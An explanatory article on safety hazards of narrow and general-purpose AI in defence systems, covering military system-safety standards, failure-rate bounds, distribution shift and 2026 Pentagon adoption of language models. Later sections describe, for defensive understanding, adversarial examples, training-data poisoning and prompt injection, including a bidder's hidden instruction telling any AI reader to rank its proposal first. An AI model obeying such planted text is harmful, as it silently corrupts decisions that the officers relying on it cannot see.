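# Safety hazards of narrow and general AI in defence systems

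## What a hazard is, and what narrow and general mean in a defence system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for jobs as different as sorting radar contacts and drafting personnel letters. Engineers built and trained some of these systems for a single job. Others run on general-purpose models, which attempt almost any task a user can describe. Both kinds can contribute to accidents, and specialists disagree about which deserves more worry. Their disagreement is easier to follow with the vocabulary of system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents during design.

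### Hazard, mishap, risk, mitigation

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Risk is a combination of the mishap's severity and its probability. A mitigation measure is any action that eliminates the hazard or, if that is impossible, makes the mishap less severe or less likely. For example, ice on a flight deck is a hazard, a sailor slipping on it and breaking a leg is a mishap, and spreading grit on the ice is a mitigation measure.

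Whether an AI model's error contributes to a hazard depends on the system the model is used in. Suppose an image classifier labels a helicopter as a drone. In a photo archive, the wrong label hurts nobody. If the classifier cues a gun and friendly helicopters fly within the gun's reach, the whole arrangement is a hazard, and the wrong label is what safety engineers call a causal factor, the mechanism that triggers the hazard. The Department of Defense therefore has engineers look for hazards across the hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people), intended use and operating environment together.

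A mishap is also unintentional by definition, so a missile that kills the people its crew aimed at is not a mishap. Civilian deaths can be hard to classify under this definition, and Change 1, a revision of September 2023, addressed them explicitly. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the revision defined civilian harm as death or injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects in military operations, and added mitigating such harm to the requirements that a programme may have to meet. Civilian harm is a wider category than "mishap", because an attack that goes exactly to plan can still kill civilians.

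Engineers identify hazards before they choose safeguards because the most effective measure is to pick a design that lacks the hazard, and a team can do that only while the design is still open. The Department of Defense ranks the other measures below this one, in falling order of effectiveness: changes to the design, engineered features that interrupt an accident, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A team that starts with the safeguard tends to choose from the last group, since it can add a rule or a training course to a finished product. A promise that an operator will check every output seems to count as a procedure, and the department advises against relying on procedures and training alone for the two most severe classes of mishap.

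The first risk assessment of a hazard sets a fixed baseline, and without that baseline nobody can tell how much a safeguard has reduced the risk. A safeguard that suits one engineering discipline may also create a hazard in another.

### The severity and probability scales

After recording a hazard, engineers assign its potential mishap a severity category and a probability level. The severity scale also covers environmental damage, from minimal to significant and irreversible.

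| Severity | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness with at least one lost work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness with no lost work day | Under $100,000 |

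The probability levels have two wordings, one for a single item and one for a whole fleet. The fleet wording appears here in shortened form, with the risk level for each pairing.

| Probability across a fleet | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): continuous | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): happens frequently | High | High | Serious | Medium |
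| Occasional (C): happens several times | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): unlikely, but to be expected | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E): unlikely, but possible | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F): cannot happen | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Suppose an uncrewed supply truck relies on a vision model to stop for people in its path, and the model misses people in dust. The hazard is a truck moving through dust where soldiers walk, and the mishap would be a collision. Someone could die, so the severity is Catastrophic. If engineers expect several such collisions over the life of the fleet, the probability is Occasional, the code is 1C and the risk is High. A radar that stops the truck independently of the camera might reduce the probability to Remote, which would make the code 1D and the risk Serious. Briefing the soldiers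 may also help, but training and warnings cannot move a hazard to level F, which engineers may assign only once the hazard is gone.

The Department of Defense prefers measured frequencies to verbal judgement, and it generally treats "improbable" as less than one chance in a million. Engineers who lack such data use the verbal descriptions in the table. The estimate for the truck is only as reliable as the test data on dust.

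These scales date from May 2012, a few months before neural networks became the dominant method in image recognition. They still apply, since Hales's list of what Change 1 altered does not include them. A replacement for the standard has been under discussion for years. In October 2024, Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. An edition F would follow only if that group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. As of June 2026, the catalogue entry in GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which lists editions back to 1969, still gave Change 1 as the current version and listed no 882F.

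### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes three terms. Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones. General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, can do a wide variety of tasks, including many it was not specifically built for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a potential future AI that would equal or surpass people at all or almost all intellectual tasks.

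"Narrow" and "general-purpose" describe the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. A narrow chess program beats every human player, while a general-purpose model may be mediocre at much of what it does. AGI requires a level of ability as well as breadth, so a general-purpose model can fall far short of it.

Recent changes in official American usage have made the terms harder to keep apart. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the new name has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* says this meaning includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. It therefore covers both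 a radar classifier and a chatbot. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition, though only Congress can change the statute. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November with its programmes unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. So "Super Intelligence" in a Pentagon paper of late 2026 does not imply AGI, and may refer to a tool as narrow as one that forecasts demand for spare parts.

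Real products are even harder to classify as narrow or general. A product that guards the perimeter of a base, for example, might combine three components. An image classifier labels a vehicle in a camera image as a car or a truck and attaches a confidence score. A rule engine, which is ordinary software with no training, raises an alert if a truck has stopped near the fence after dark. A language model then turns the alert into two sentences for the duty officer. The maker could honestly sell the product as narrow, because it guards a fence, or as general-purpose, because it contains a language model. Some of its hazards also arise between components. If the classifier reports "truck" with 55 per cent confidence and the officer reads that a truck has stopped at the north gate, the message has left out the classifier's uncertainty. Engineers who tested each component separately could pass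 them all without noticing this problem.

The distinction also blurs when a developer confines a broad tool to a small job. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that uses a curated set of approved procedures to answer US Army recruiters' questions, such as which waiver an applicant needs. Its job is narrow, but if such a tool is built on a general-purpose model, the model is still general-purpose by the definition above, which is based on what a model can do, not what its owner intends it to do.

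MIL-STD-882E does not distinguish between narrow and general AI. It applies to the whole system, including people, and its definition of software covers commercial products, so a licensed language model falls under the same duties as custom code. But those duties bind a programme only where a solicitation or contract requires the standard. A user may start using a model on an office platform for a safety-relevant task because it is convenient, even though no contract covers that task.

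### Advice and action

A decision-support system informs or recommends, and a person decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects and engages targets without further human input. Narrow and general AI can each fill either role. The classifier that confuses helicopters with drones supports a decision when it draws a box on a gunner's screen. If an engineer connects it to the trigger, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon, and the hazard is far worse even though its error rate is the same. A language model that summarises intelligence reports is decision support, but a designer could also let its output pick the targets, although that would be unwise.

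Much military AI fits neither description. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* describes a force of AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps with software tools) whose missions include running, defending and attacking networks. An agent that changes a network setting does more than advise, but it isn't a weapon that selects and engages targets. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that a human was in the loop for all of the work, and that his staff were deciding, daily and weekly, what the agents could do on their own. An agent's role can therefore widen in small steps while the underlying model stays the same, and a hazard analysis may be out of date within months. MIL-STD-882E grades software by its control authority, but someone has to notice when an agent's grade has changed.

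### Where armed forces use each kind in 2026

Narrow AI is the older of the two and the harder to count, since it is spread across sensors, weapons and planning software. Its use in supply work is growing. The Defense Logistics Agency, which handles $55 billion to $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year, aims to use predictive analytics to predict shortages, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. Some weapon parts take two to five years to reach the troops, so an early forecast is valuable, and a wrong one may go unnoticed for a long time. Maven is the best-known American system used in targeting.

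General-purpose AI has spread faster, and the Pentagon publishes figures on its use. The department offers commercial language models to service members, civilian staff and contractors through GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Two months later the platform had passed one million unique users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By early July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). By the start of September it also offered ChatGPT and Grok and was open to three million people, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

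The September figures for GenAI.mil conflict. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) put the number of users in a single week at more than two million. Both counts cannot be current, because the number of people who have ever used the platform can't be smaller than the number who used it in one week. Mazol's number nearly matches the July figure and is probably old. The better estimate is therefore two million or more, about two thirds of the workforce, though it rests on an official's word and a "user" may be someone who asked one question.

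For comparison, Mazol said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. A senior official said earlier in 2026 that staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform, as Harper also reports. Most of this is probably office work, since back-office tasks were a stated purpose of GenAI.mil from the start, but some of it is closer to operations. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and that another had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures measure speed, and both come from Hetrick, whose team built the tools. Mazol also said that the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them closer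 to planning and intelligence.

But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the same September conference that computing capacity was short and that the department needed models of the right size and scope for each use. If the department acts on that, it may move some jobs from large general-purpose models to smaller, more specialised ones, for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Three views

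One view is that narrow systems are safer because engineers can state the conditions in which such a system should work, test it there and so bound its failures. Another is that general-purpose systems bring a new kind of hazard because of their breadth and the way people direct them through language, and that methods designed for single-task machines may miss it. A third view is that the kind of AI matters less than the job an armed force gives it and how the organisation staffs, trains and supervises the teams around it.

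## The view that narrow systems are safer because their failures can be bounded

Take a classifier that sorts the vehicles in a camera image under four labels: tank, truck, car and bus. If every vehicle it meets is one of those four, it can go wrong in exactly twelve ways, because each vehicle can get any of three wrong labels. An engineer can write down all twelve, work out what each would lead to in the wider system, and give each a severity. "Tank" for a bus might end in a strike on civilians, while "truck" for a car might only put a wrong entry in a log. The engineer can then run the classifier on images with known answers and count how often each error occurs. A model that writes free text has no such list. (Developers can also confine a language model to four permitted answers, though that may not remove its other hazards.)

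The case for narrow AI also depends on stated operating conditions. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a study for the US Navy, distinguishes closed worlds from open ones. Checking a face against a list of people allowed into a building is a closed-world task because the possible answers are limited in advance, whereas naming any face at all is an open-world task. In a closed world, engineers can often give a conditional guarantee, which holds as long as certain assumptions do. For example, if requests to a computer never arrive faster than a stated rate and no hardware fails, engineers can guarantee an answer within a stated time. They can't guarantee this if requests can arrive at any rate.

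A narrow AI system allows a similar claim, for example, that a classifier mislabels fewer than one vehicle in a thousand by day, in dry weather, with a specified camera, at up to 500 metres. A crew can check those conditions before switching the system on. If it starts to rain, a sensor can warn them that the claim no longer applies.

### The 3/n bound

Engineers need trials to support a claim like "fewer than one in a thousand". If the trials are independent and the classifier fails each one with an unknown probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Engineers usually take the upper bound on p to be the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore put the failure rate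 below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A single failure in those 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

A low bound on a failure rate takes many trials to establish. If an engineer reads the Department of Defense's one-in-a-million threshold for "improbable" as a rate per use, showing that a system meets it takes about three million trials without a failure. Public data on military vehicles are far scarcer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of classification failures, uses a public collection of 18 types of military vehicle with about 50 images of each. Classifying all 50 images of a type correctly would only show that the error rate for that type is below about 6 per cent.

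The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of one truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The bound applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so a developer who retrains the model has to run new trials.

Most importantly, the trials have to resemble use. Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 trials took place in dust and that the classifier never failed. The overall bound is 0.1 per cent, but the bound for dust, based on only 60 trials, is about 5 per cent. If the unit moves to a desert where dust is normal, 5 per cent is the relevant figure. Kroll and Berzins describe the same problem with a targeting system tested on land in a temperate zone and then used by a navy in the tropics or near deserts. They recommend a separate error rate for each condition that matters. Somebody who knows the domain has to choose those conditions, because no algorithm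 can find the right grouping from the data alone.

### Distribution shift

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a targeting model that was trained on images of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The example shows how distribution shift works.

If a model is trained to tell tanks from trucks in forest images, an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match the known answers. This favours whatever separates the vehicles in those images, perhaps a dark outline against leaves. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and training sets the boundaries between lists labelled "tank" and lists labelled "truck". A desert image has a bright background, hard shadows and dusty paint, so its list may fall where the training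 images gave no evidence about where the boundary should be. The model still produces a label, which looks the same as a well-founded one.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe a less obvious case. Developers may train a model on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep tuning it to do better on that test, it can get worse in tropical settings, even though its training data included them.

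Experiments published since 2025 show how large the drop can be. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) photographed 40 types of vehicle in five kinds of scenery from a drone with synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along the flight path. They then tested ten classifiers, changing one condition at a time between training and test. The same laboratory had pre-trained one of them, SARATR-X, on radar images.

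| Change between training and test | Accuracy of SARATR-X | Best of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar signal | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Steeper view (15° to 30°, 45° and 60°) | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Vehicles facing other directions | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Scenery (sand and bare soil to city, factory and woodland) | 19.5% | 33.6% |

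In woodland alone, SARATR-X scored 2.7 per cent, about the same as picking one of the 40 labels at random. The vehicles were civilian cars, buses, trucks and special-purpose vehicles, so the figures do not apply directly to tanks. The models also had fewer training images in the scenery test, 19,584 compared with 68,091. That probably explains only a small part of the fall, because SARATR-X scored 85.2 per cent in another matched test with 18,071 training images and 50 types of vehicle.

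These results partly support the view that failures can be bounded. SARATR-X lost about seven percentage points on a new radar band and 77 on new scenery, so engineers can learn which changes matter and write them into the operating conditions. But they have to run the experiment first, and often nobody has. According to *SULAND v2* (2026), few studies of camera-based landmine detection have tested detectors outside their training conditions, so the published scores do not show which detectors would stay reliable on new ground.

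In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the US Navy and Air Force, trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle and tested them on real images. They trained 50 copies of each classifier, which differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy on the real images was between 11 and 26 per cent, but rose to between 73 and 92 per cent when the team added heavy random noise to the training images. Developers can therefore sometimes correct for differences between training data and real data, although this team chose the noise level by checking against the same real images.

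The team then tried the improved copies on real images from a steeper angle. The 50 copies scored from 10.5 to 95.6 per cent, with an average of 54. The test used only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, all 50 copies had the same design, data and training procedure, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the next. This is a strong reason to restart the count of trials after retraining.

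An obvious safeguard is an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. Rainey and colleagues tested one that flags a new image if the model's internal representation of it is too far from those of all the training images. They set the threshold to flag about 1 per cent of familiar images and looked closely at four of the 50 copies.

The alarm flagged between 48 and 92 per cent of the simulated images without the added noise, although the copies labelled at least 91 per cent of them correctly. It flagged at most 32 per cent of the real images from the usual angle, although accuracy was lower on these. The alarm had some value, since all four copies did better on the real images it let through than on those it flagged, but they still got between 8 and 24 per cent of the unflagged images wrong. An alarm like this can't reliably keep a system within the conditions under which the bound on its failures holds.

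Developers can do more if they know where a system will be used. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used generative AI to make extra labelled aerial images for training. Their vehicle detectors scored 4 to 23 per cent better in new regions than detectors trained only on images from the original region. An army with months to prepare for a known theatre could do something similar, but one that deploys at a week's notice may not have time.

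### Incidental cues

Sometimes a model scores well on its test because it has learned the wrong thing. Kroll and Berzins retell a story about an early system built to tell Soviet tanks from others. Most of the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken at night, so the system could do well by detecting how dark a photograph was. They think the story is probably apocryphal, but a real example raises the same worry.

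Liu and colleagues report that more than half of the studies on recognising targets in radar images still use MSTAR, an American data set from the 1990s. Its vehicles stand on grass in the centre of the image, and most of the public images come from one location. Classifiers reach nearly 99 per cent accuracy on it. Liu and colleagues warn that the backgrounds in MSTAR correlate with the vehicles, so some of that accuracy may come from recognising the background. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) also names correlations that hold only within one data set as a reason why accuracy falls in new conditions.

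Training rewards anything that reduces errors, and a patch of background may be easier to learn than the shape of a turret. The test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so they contain the same cue and the model scores well. In the field, the cue is missing and the model makes errors. A larger test from the same site doesn't help. With 30,000 failure-free trials, the bound on the failure rate would shrink to 0.01 per cent, but the model would still rely on the background. Engineers need test images from another site, or images in which they have deliberately separated the vehicle from its usual background.

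A buyer who compares models only under matched conditions can choose the wrong one. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, HDANet, whose training includes separating the vehicle from its surroundings, performed best in new scenery. It scored 27.6 per cent in woodland, against 2.7 per cent for SARATR-X. Under matched conditions, however, HDANet scored only 89.1 per cent, against 96.4 per cent for SARATR-X.

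### Forced choice and false confidence

The list of twelve errors is complete only if every vehicle is a tank, truck, car or bus. Real scenes contain other things, and an ordinary classifier must still give each of them one of those four labels.

When a classifier with two labels, tank and truck, is shown a bus, it first computes a raw score for each label, say 5.0 for "tank" and 1.5 for "truck". A standard formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 148.4 and 4.5, and divides each result by their sum, 152.9. "Tank" gets 97 per cent and "truck" gets 3 per cent.

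The formula divides 100 per cent between the known labels, which don't include "neither". So 97 per cent means that the model scored the image much higher for tank than for truck, not that the object is probably a tank. The percentage depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of −2.0 and −5.5 would also give 97 per cent, though both are far lower. A rule that ignores detections below 90 per cent would accept this bus as a tank.

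Adding a label for "none of the above" helps, but Kroll and Berzins point out that the classification method needs special support for it and that its error rate is hard to bound. Developers can collect pictures of buses but not of a vehicle that an enemy has not built yet, and a system may not even detect that such a vehicle is new. The alarm that Rainey and colleagues tested flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of pure noise. Those are easy cases for a radar classifier, however, and the team did not test the alarm on an unfamiliar vehicle, the case that would concern a gun crew.

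Broader labels are another option. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) put cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single "vehicle" class so that detectors built for civilian images could be included in a military test. A detector with that label cannot mistake a bus for a tank, but a person or another system then has to tell them apart.

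### Deliberate deception

An enemy can also cause these errors on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the model handles correctly but gets a different label. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which small changes to an image most favour the wrong label, apply them and repeat. If an image of a real tank scores 5.0 for "tank" and 1.5 for "truck", the attacker has to shift the gap by just over 3.5 points for the model to label it a truck. This is harder outside the laboratory, where the attacker has to use paint, netting or decoys, often without a copy of the model. Kroll and Berzins reported in 2022 that every known defence had failed against adversarial examples, although one recent advance had improved matters.

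The 3/n bound doesn't hold when an enemy can choose what the system meets, because it treats the trials as a random sample of those situations. If a classifier gets one scene in a thousand wrong, and an enemy finds one of those scenes and can reproduce it, the classifier may fail every time. Kroll and Berzins therefore want designers of military systems to use monitoring, backup systems and hardware interlocks to prepare for opponents who deliberately break the assumptions behind a guarantee.

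Few attacks of this kind are on public record. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that most attacks in a public database of AI incidents were experiments that hurt nobody. In one case, researchers showed they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer into the oncoming lane. Armed forces have little reason to publish attacks that work on them, so the record probably understates the problem.

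### A naval list of failures

It is not clear whether engineers can list the failures of a narrow system. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), a paper for a naval acquisition symposium, draws on earlier work to set out failure modes for machine learning in weapons.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Faulty or poor recommendations | Biased, skewed or uncertain outputs |
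| Problems between people and machine | Operators distrust the system, trust it too much, ignore it, misunderstand it or introduce errors |
| Attack | An adversary takes control, corrupts the system and its outputs, jams it or shuts it down, or gains access to its information |

The paper lists 31 root causes of these failure modes, such as mislabelled data and a lack of rare examples. It multiplies these by "at least 15" weapon functions, from transport to detonation, to get at least 465 combinations for safety reviewers to assess. (Its table of functions has only 13 rows, which would make 403.) A team of analysts could manage either number, which supports the view that people can list the failures of narrow systems.

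Measuring the rates is much harder. Eleven of the 31 causes concern operators or attackers, and no set of test images would reveal how often those occur. In one of the paper's examples, a ship's crew downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The download breaks off several times and the integrity check goes wrong, so the crew wrongly believe they have a good copy. Any failure rate engineers measured ashore applies to a different version of the software. Nagy and Miller add that line-by-line code review, the usual check on critical software, is impractical for a trained model.

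A known failure rate may also be too high. Nagy and Miller point out that 90 per cent accuracy is fine for recommending shoes, but not for telling a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower.

### Recorded harm and exposure

Critics of this view can also cite Hoffmann's report, which draws on an earlier CSET study of more than 200 incidents and a new random sample of 200. AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents in the new sample and was the most common cause of harm. Many of the cases she describes involve single-purpose systems, including at least eleven wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. She concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability.

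Incident counts don't account for how often people use each kind of system. Suppose that narrow systems caused 90 incidents in 9 billion uses and general-purpose systems caused 10 in 100 million. Narrow systems would account for nine times as many incidents, but general-purpose systems would be ten times as dangerous per use. Hoffmann gives no usage figures. She acknowledges that her sample depends on what journalists choose to report, and she does not break down the 89 failures by kind of AI.

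This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that narrow systems are safer. Without exposure data, either narrow or general systems could turn out to be safer. The incidents do refute the stronger claim that a system is safe because it is narrow, since serious harm from even a few narrow systems disproves it.

Hoffmann's Arkansas case is especially relevant to the claim that failures can be bounded. The state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. The algorithm had one task and one kind of output, so a test on past cases with known answers would probably have exposed the fault. Despite continuing complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect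 the software.

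## The view that general systems bring hazards of a new kind

People who see general-purpose models as a new kind of hazard start from the fact that these models do many jobs, and that much of this work has no single right answer. The Arkansas algorithm had only one job, and officials could work out what a right answer looked like. People who hold this view also point to failures that arise because users direct the models in ordinary language and increasingly let them act.

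### No fixed task

Engineers can bound a classifier's failure rate by testing it on a sample of images like those it will process in use. The 3/n bound then applies to images of that sort, even though a greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels can take far more forms than anyone could test. Nobody can draw such a sample for a general-purpose model without knowing what its users will ask. Suppose a supply officer checks 3,000 of a model's summaries of fuel requests and finds no errors. That puts the error rate for fuel summaries below about 0.1 per cent. If a colleague then asks the same model whether a bridge can carry a loaded truck, the 3,000 summaries are no evidence that its answer will be correct.

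The errors are also harder to list. The classifier with four labels could go wrong in twelve ways, because it could mistake each label for any of the other three. A summary can misstate a number, drop a condition, merge two units into one or leave out an important paragraph, and two experienced officers might disagree about whether an omission is an error. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on generative AI, describes such outputs as open-ended and difficult to enumerate.

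Proponents of this view add that the same input can produce different outputs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gets a question wrong 5 per cent of the time, an engineer who asks it once has a 95 per cent chance of missing the problem. Engineers can switch off most of this randomness, but a repeatable answer may still be wrong.

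Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, base much of their case against military use of general-purpose models on the models' lack of a defined task. They argue that safety depends on the use and the setting, so no valid test of "general" safety can exist. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and there is no standard assessment for a generic vehicle. By the same reasoning, a high score on puzzles is not evidence that a model can support command and control. They also argue that training a model for general tasks, rather than military ones alone, adds failure modes that a safety team must address.

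Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its content. Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Some AI developers and researchers apply the term to claims that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, for example, without stating an application or a figure for the tolerable risk. An officer responsible for managing risk could mistake such a document for a traditional safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set the tolerable risk, as they think happened with nuclear power. They also reject "as good as the average person" as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

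This argument is stronger against general benchmarks than against general-purpose models. If safety depends on how a model is used, an army can choose one use, such as summarising fuel requests, and test the model for it. Khlaaf and Myers West accept assessments of specific uses. But an army cannot test this way on an office platform with two million users, because nobody chooses the uses in advance.

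### Fluent and false

Language models produce hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, by the same process as true ones. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to predict which fragment of text comes next. If a user asks for the load limit of an obscure bridge, the model may produce "40 tonnes" because sentences about bridges often continue that way. This process doesn't include looking up the bridge. Further training can make "I don't know" a more probable answer, but it can't guarantee that the model gives that answer whenever it should.

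Fluency makes the error hard to notice. When a person gives an exact figure in a confident tone, that is some evidence that they checked it. A model can produce the same tone and precision whether or not the figure has been checked. A wrong load limit in a clear sentence doesn't put the reader on guard the way a garbled sentence would.

The classifier that is 97 per cent confident that a bus is a tank has a similar flaw, but a crew only needs to check the label. A two-page summary might contain 60 statements. If each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being false, about a quarter of such summaries would contain at least one false statement, and the reader would not know which statements were false. Developers can make a model work from supplied documents and cite a passage for each statement. This helps if somebody reads the passages, but checking all 60 statements may take most of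 the time the summary was supposed to save.

### Hidden instructions and poisoned data

Conventional software usually keeps commands apart from data. A spreadsheet does not act on a cell that contains the words "delete this file". A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the documents it has to read as one long text, with no dependable barrier between commands and the rest. An outsider who can get a sentence into one of those documents may therefore be able to steer the output. Specialists call this prompt injection. For example, a company bidding for a contract might hide an instruction in its proposal for any AI reading the file to rank the bid first. The procurement officer would see nothing unusual in the proposal or the ranking.

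An attacker who fools a four-label classifier can get one of three wrong labels, but one who hides an instruction in text that a general model reads may get the model to do anything it has permission to do, such as send a file or change an order. Raza and colleagues give a related warning that tools extend the attack surface beyond the model itself. Removing a permission therefore protects the system more than telling the model to ignore suspicious text.

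Outsiders can also interfere earlier, through the training data. Developers collect much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Raza and colleagues note that attackers can plant harmful patterns there, and that nobody can check trillions of text fragments by hand. If a planted pattern affects only questions about one port or one type of radar, ordinary tests would probably miss it.

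Khlaaf and Myers West add that commercial models are not properly separated from those in military use, so weaknesses in the commercial supply chain can reach military systems. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are "not recommended for operational use cases". The research they cite on this point mostly shows what attackers could do, and they describe no confirmed case of a poisoned model in an armed force.

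Attackers can poison the training data of narrow systems too. But an army can take its own photographs of vehicles and control who handles them, whereas few armies could gather and check enough text to train a large language model. In practice, most must either trust a supplier's data or do without the model.

### One model behind many tools

Developers build many different tools on the same base model, so one flaw can make them all fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose three independent reviewers check a target description and each misses 5 per cent of errors. All three will miss the same error about once in 8,000 times. If the reviewers are instead agents built on one base model, and they miss exactly the same errors, all three will miss an error 5 per cent of the time, which is 400 times as often. Real agents would probably fall between these two rates, since their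 instructions and documents differ. The safety team can't assume the once-in-8,000 rate without testing the agents together.

This is a practical concern at the Pentagon, where the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil rely on models from a few companies, so many of them must share a base model. If a supplier changes that model, all the tools built on it may change at once, and every earlier test result for those tools is then in doubt.

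Narrow systems can also share weaknesses, as radar classifiers trained on the same MSTAR images may. A shared base model does make repair easier, since a supplier can fix thousands of tools at once. But a fault in a language model can affect intelligence summaries, supply orders and computer code at the same time, whereas a fault in radar classifiers affects only radar classification.

### Long chains of steps

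An agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a single wrong step spoils the result, the chance of getting 50 steps right is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting all 50 right, it would have to get each step right about 99.98 per cent of the time, or fail about once in 5,000 steps. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale of safety integrity levels, which grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed. A rate of one failure in 5,000 falls in the third of its four levels.

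The 60 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If a check catches four out of five errors, the chance of a correct result after 50 steps rises to about 90 per cent. Errors may also cluster. In an extreme case, a model might fail at every step of one task in a hundred and make no errors in the others, so 99 per cent of its tasks would come out right. The calculation therefore shows how quickly small error rates can add up, but not how often a particular agent will fail.

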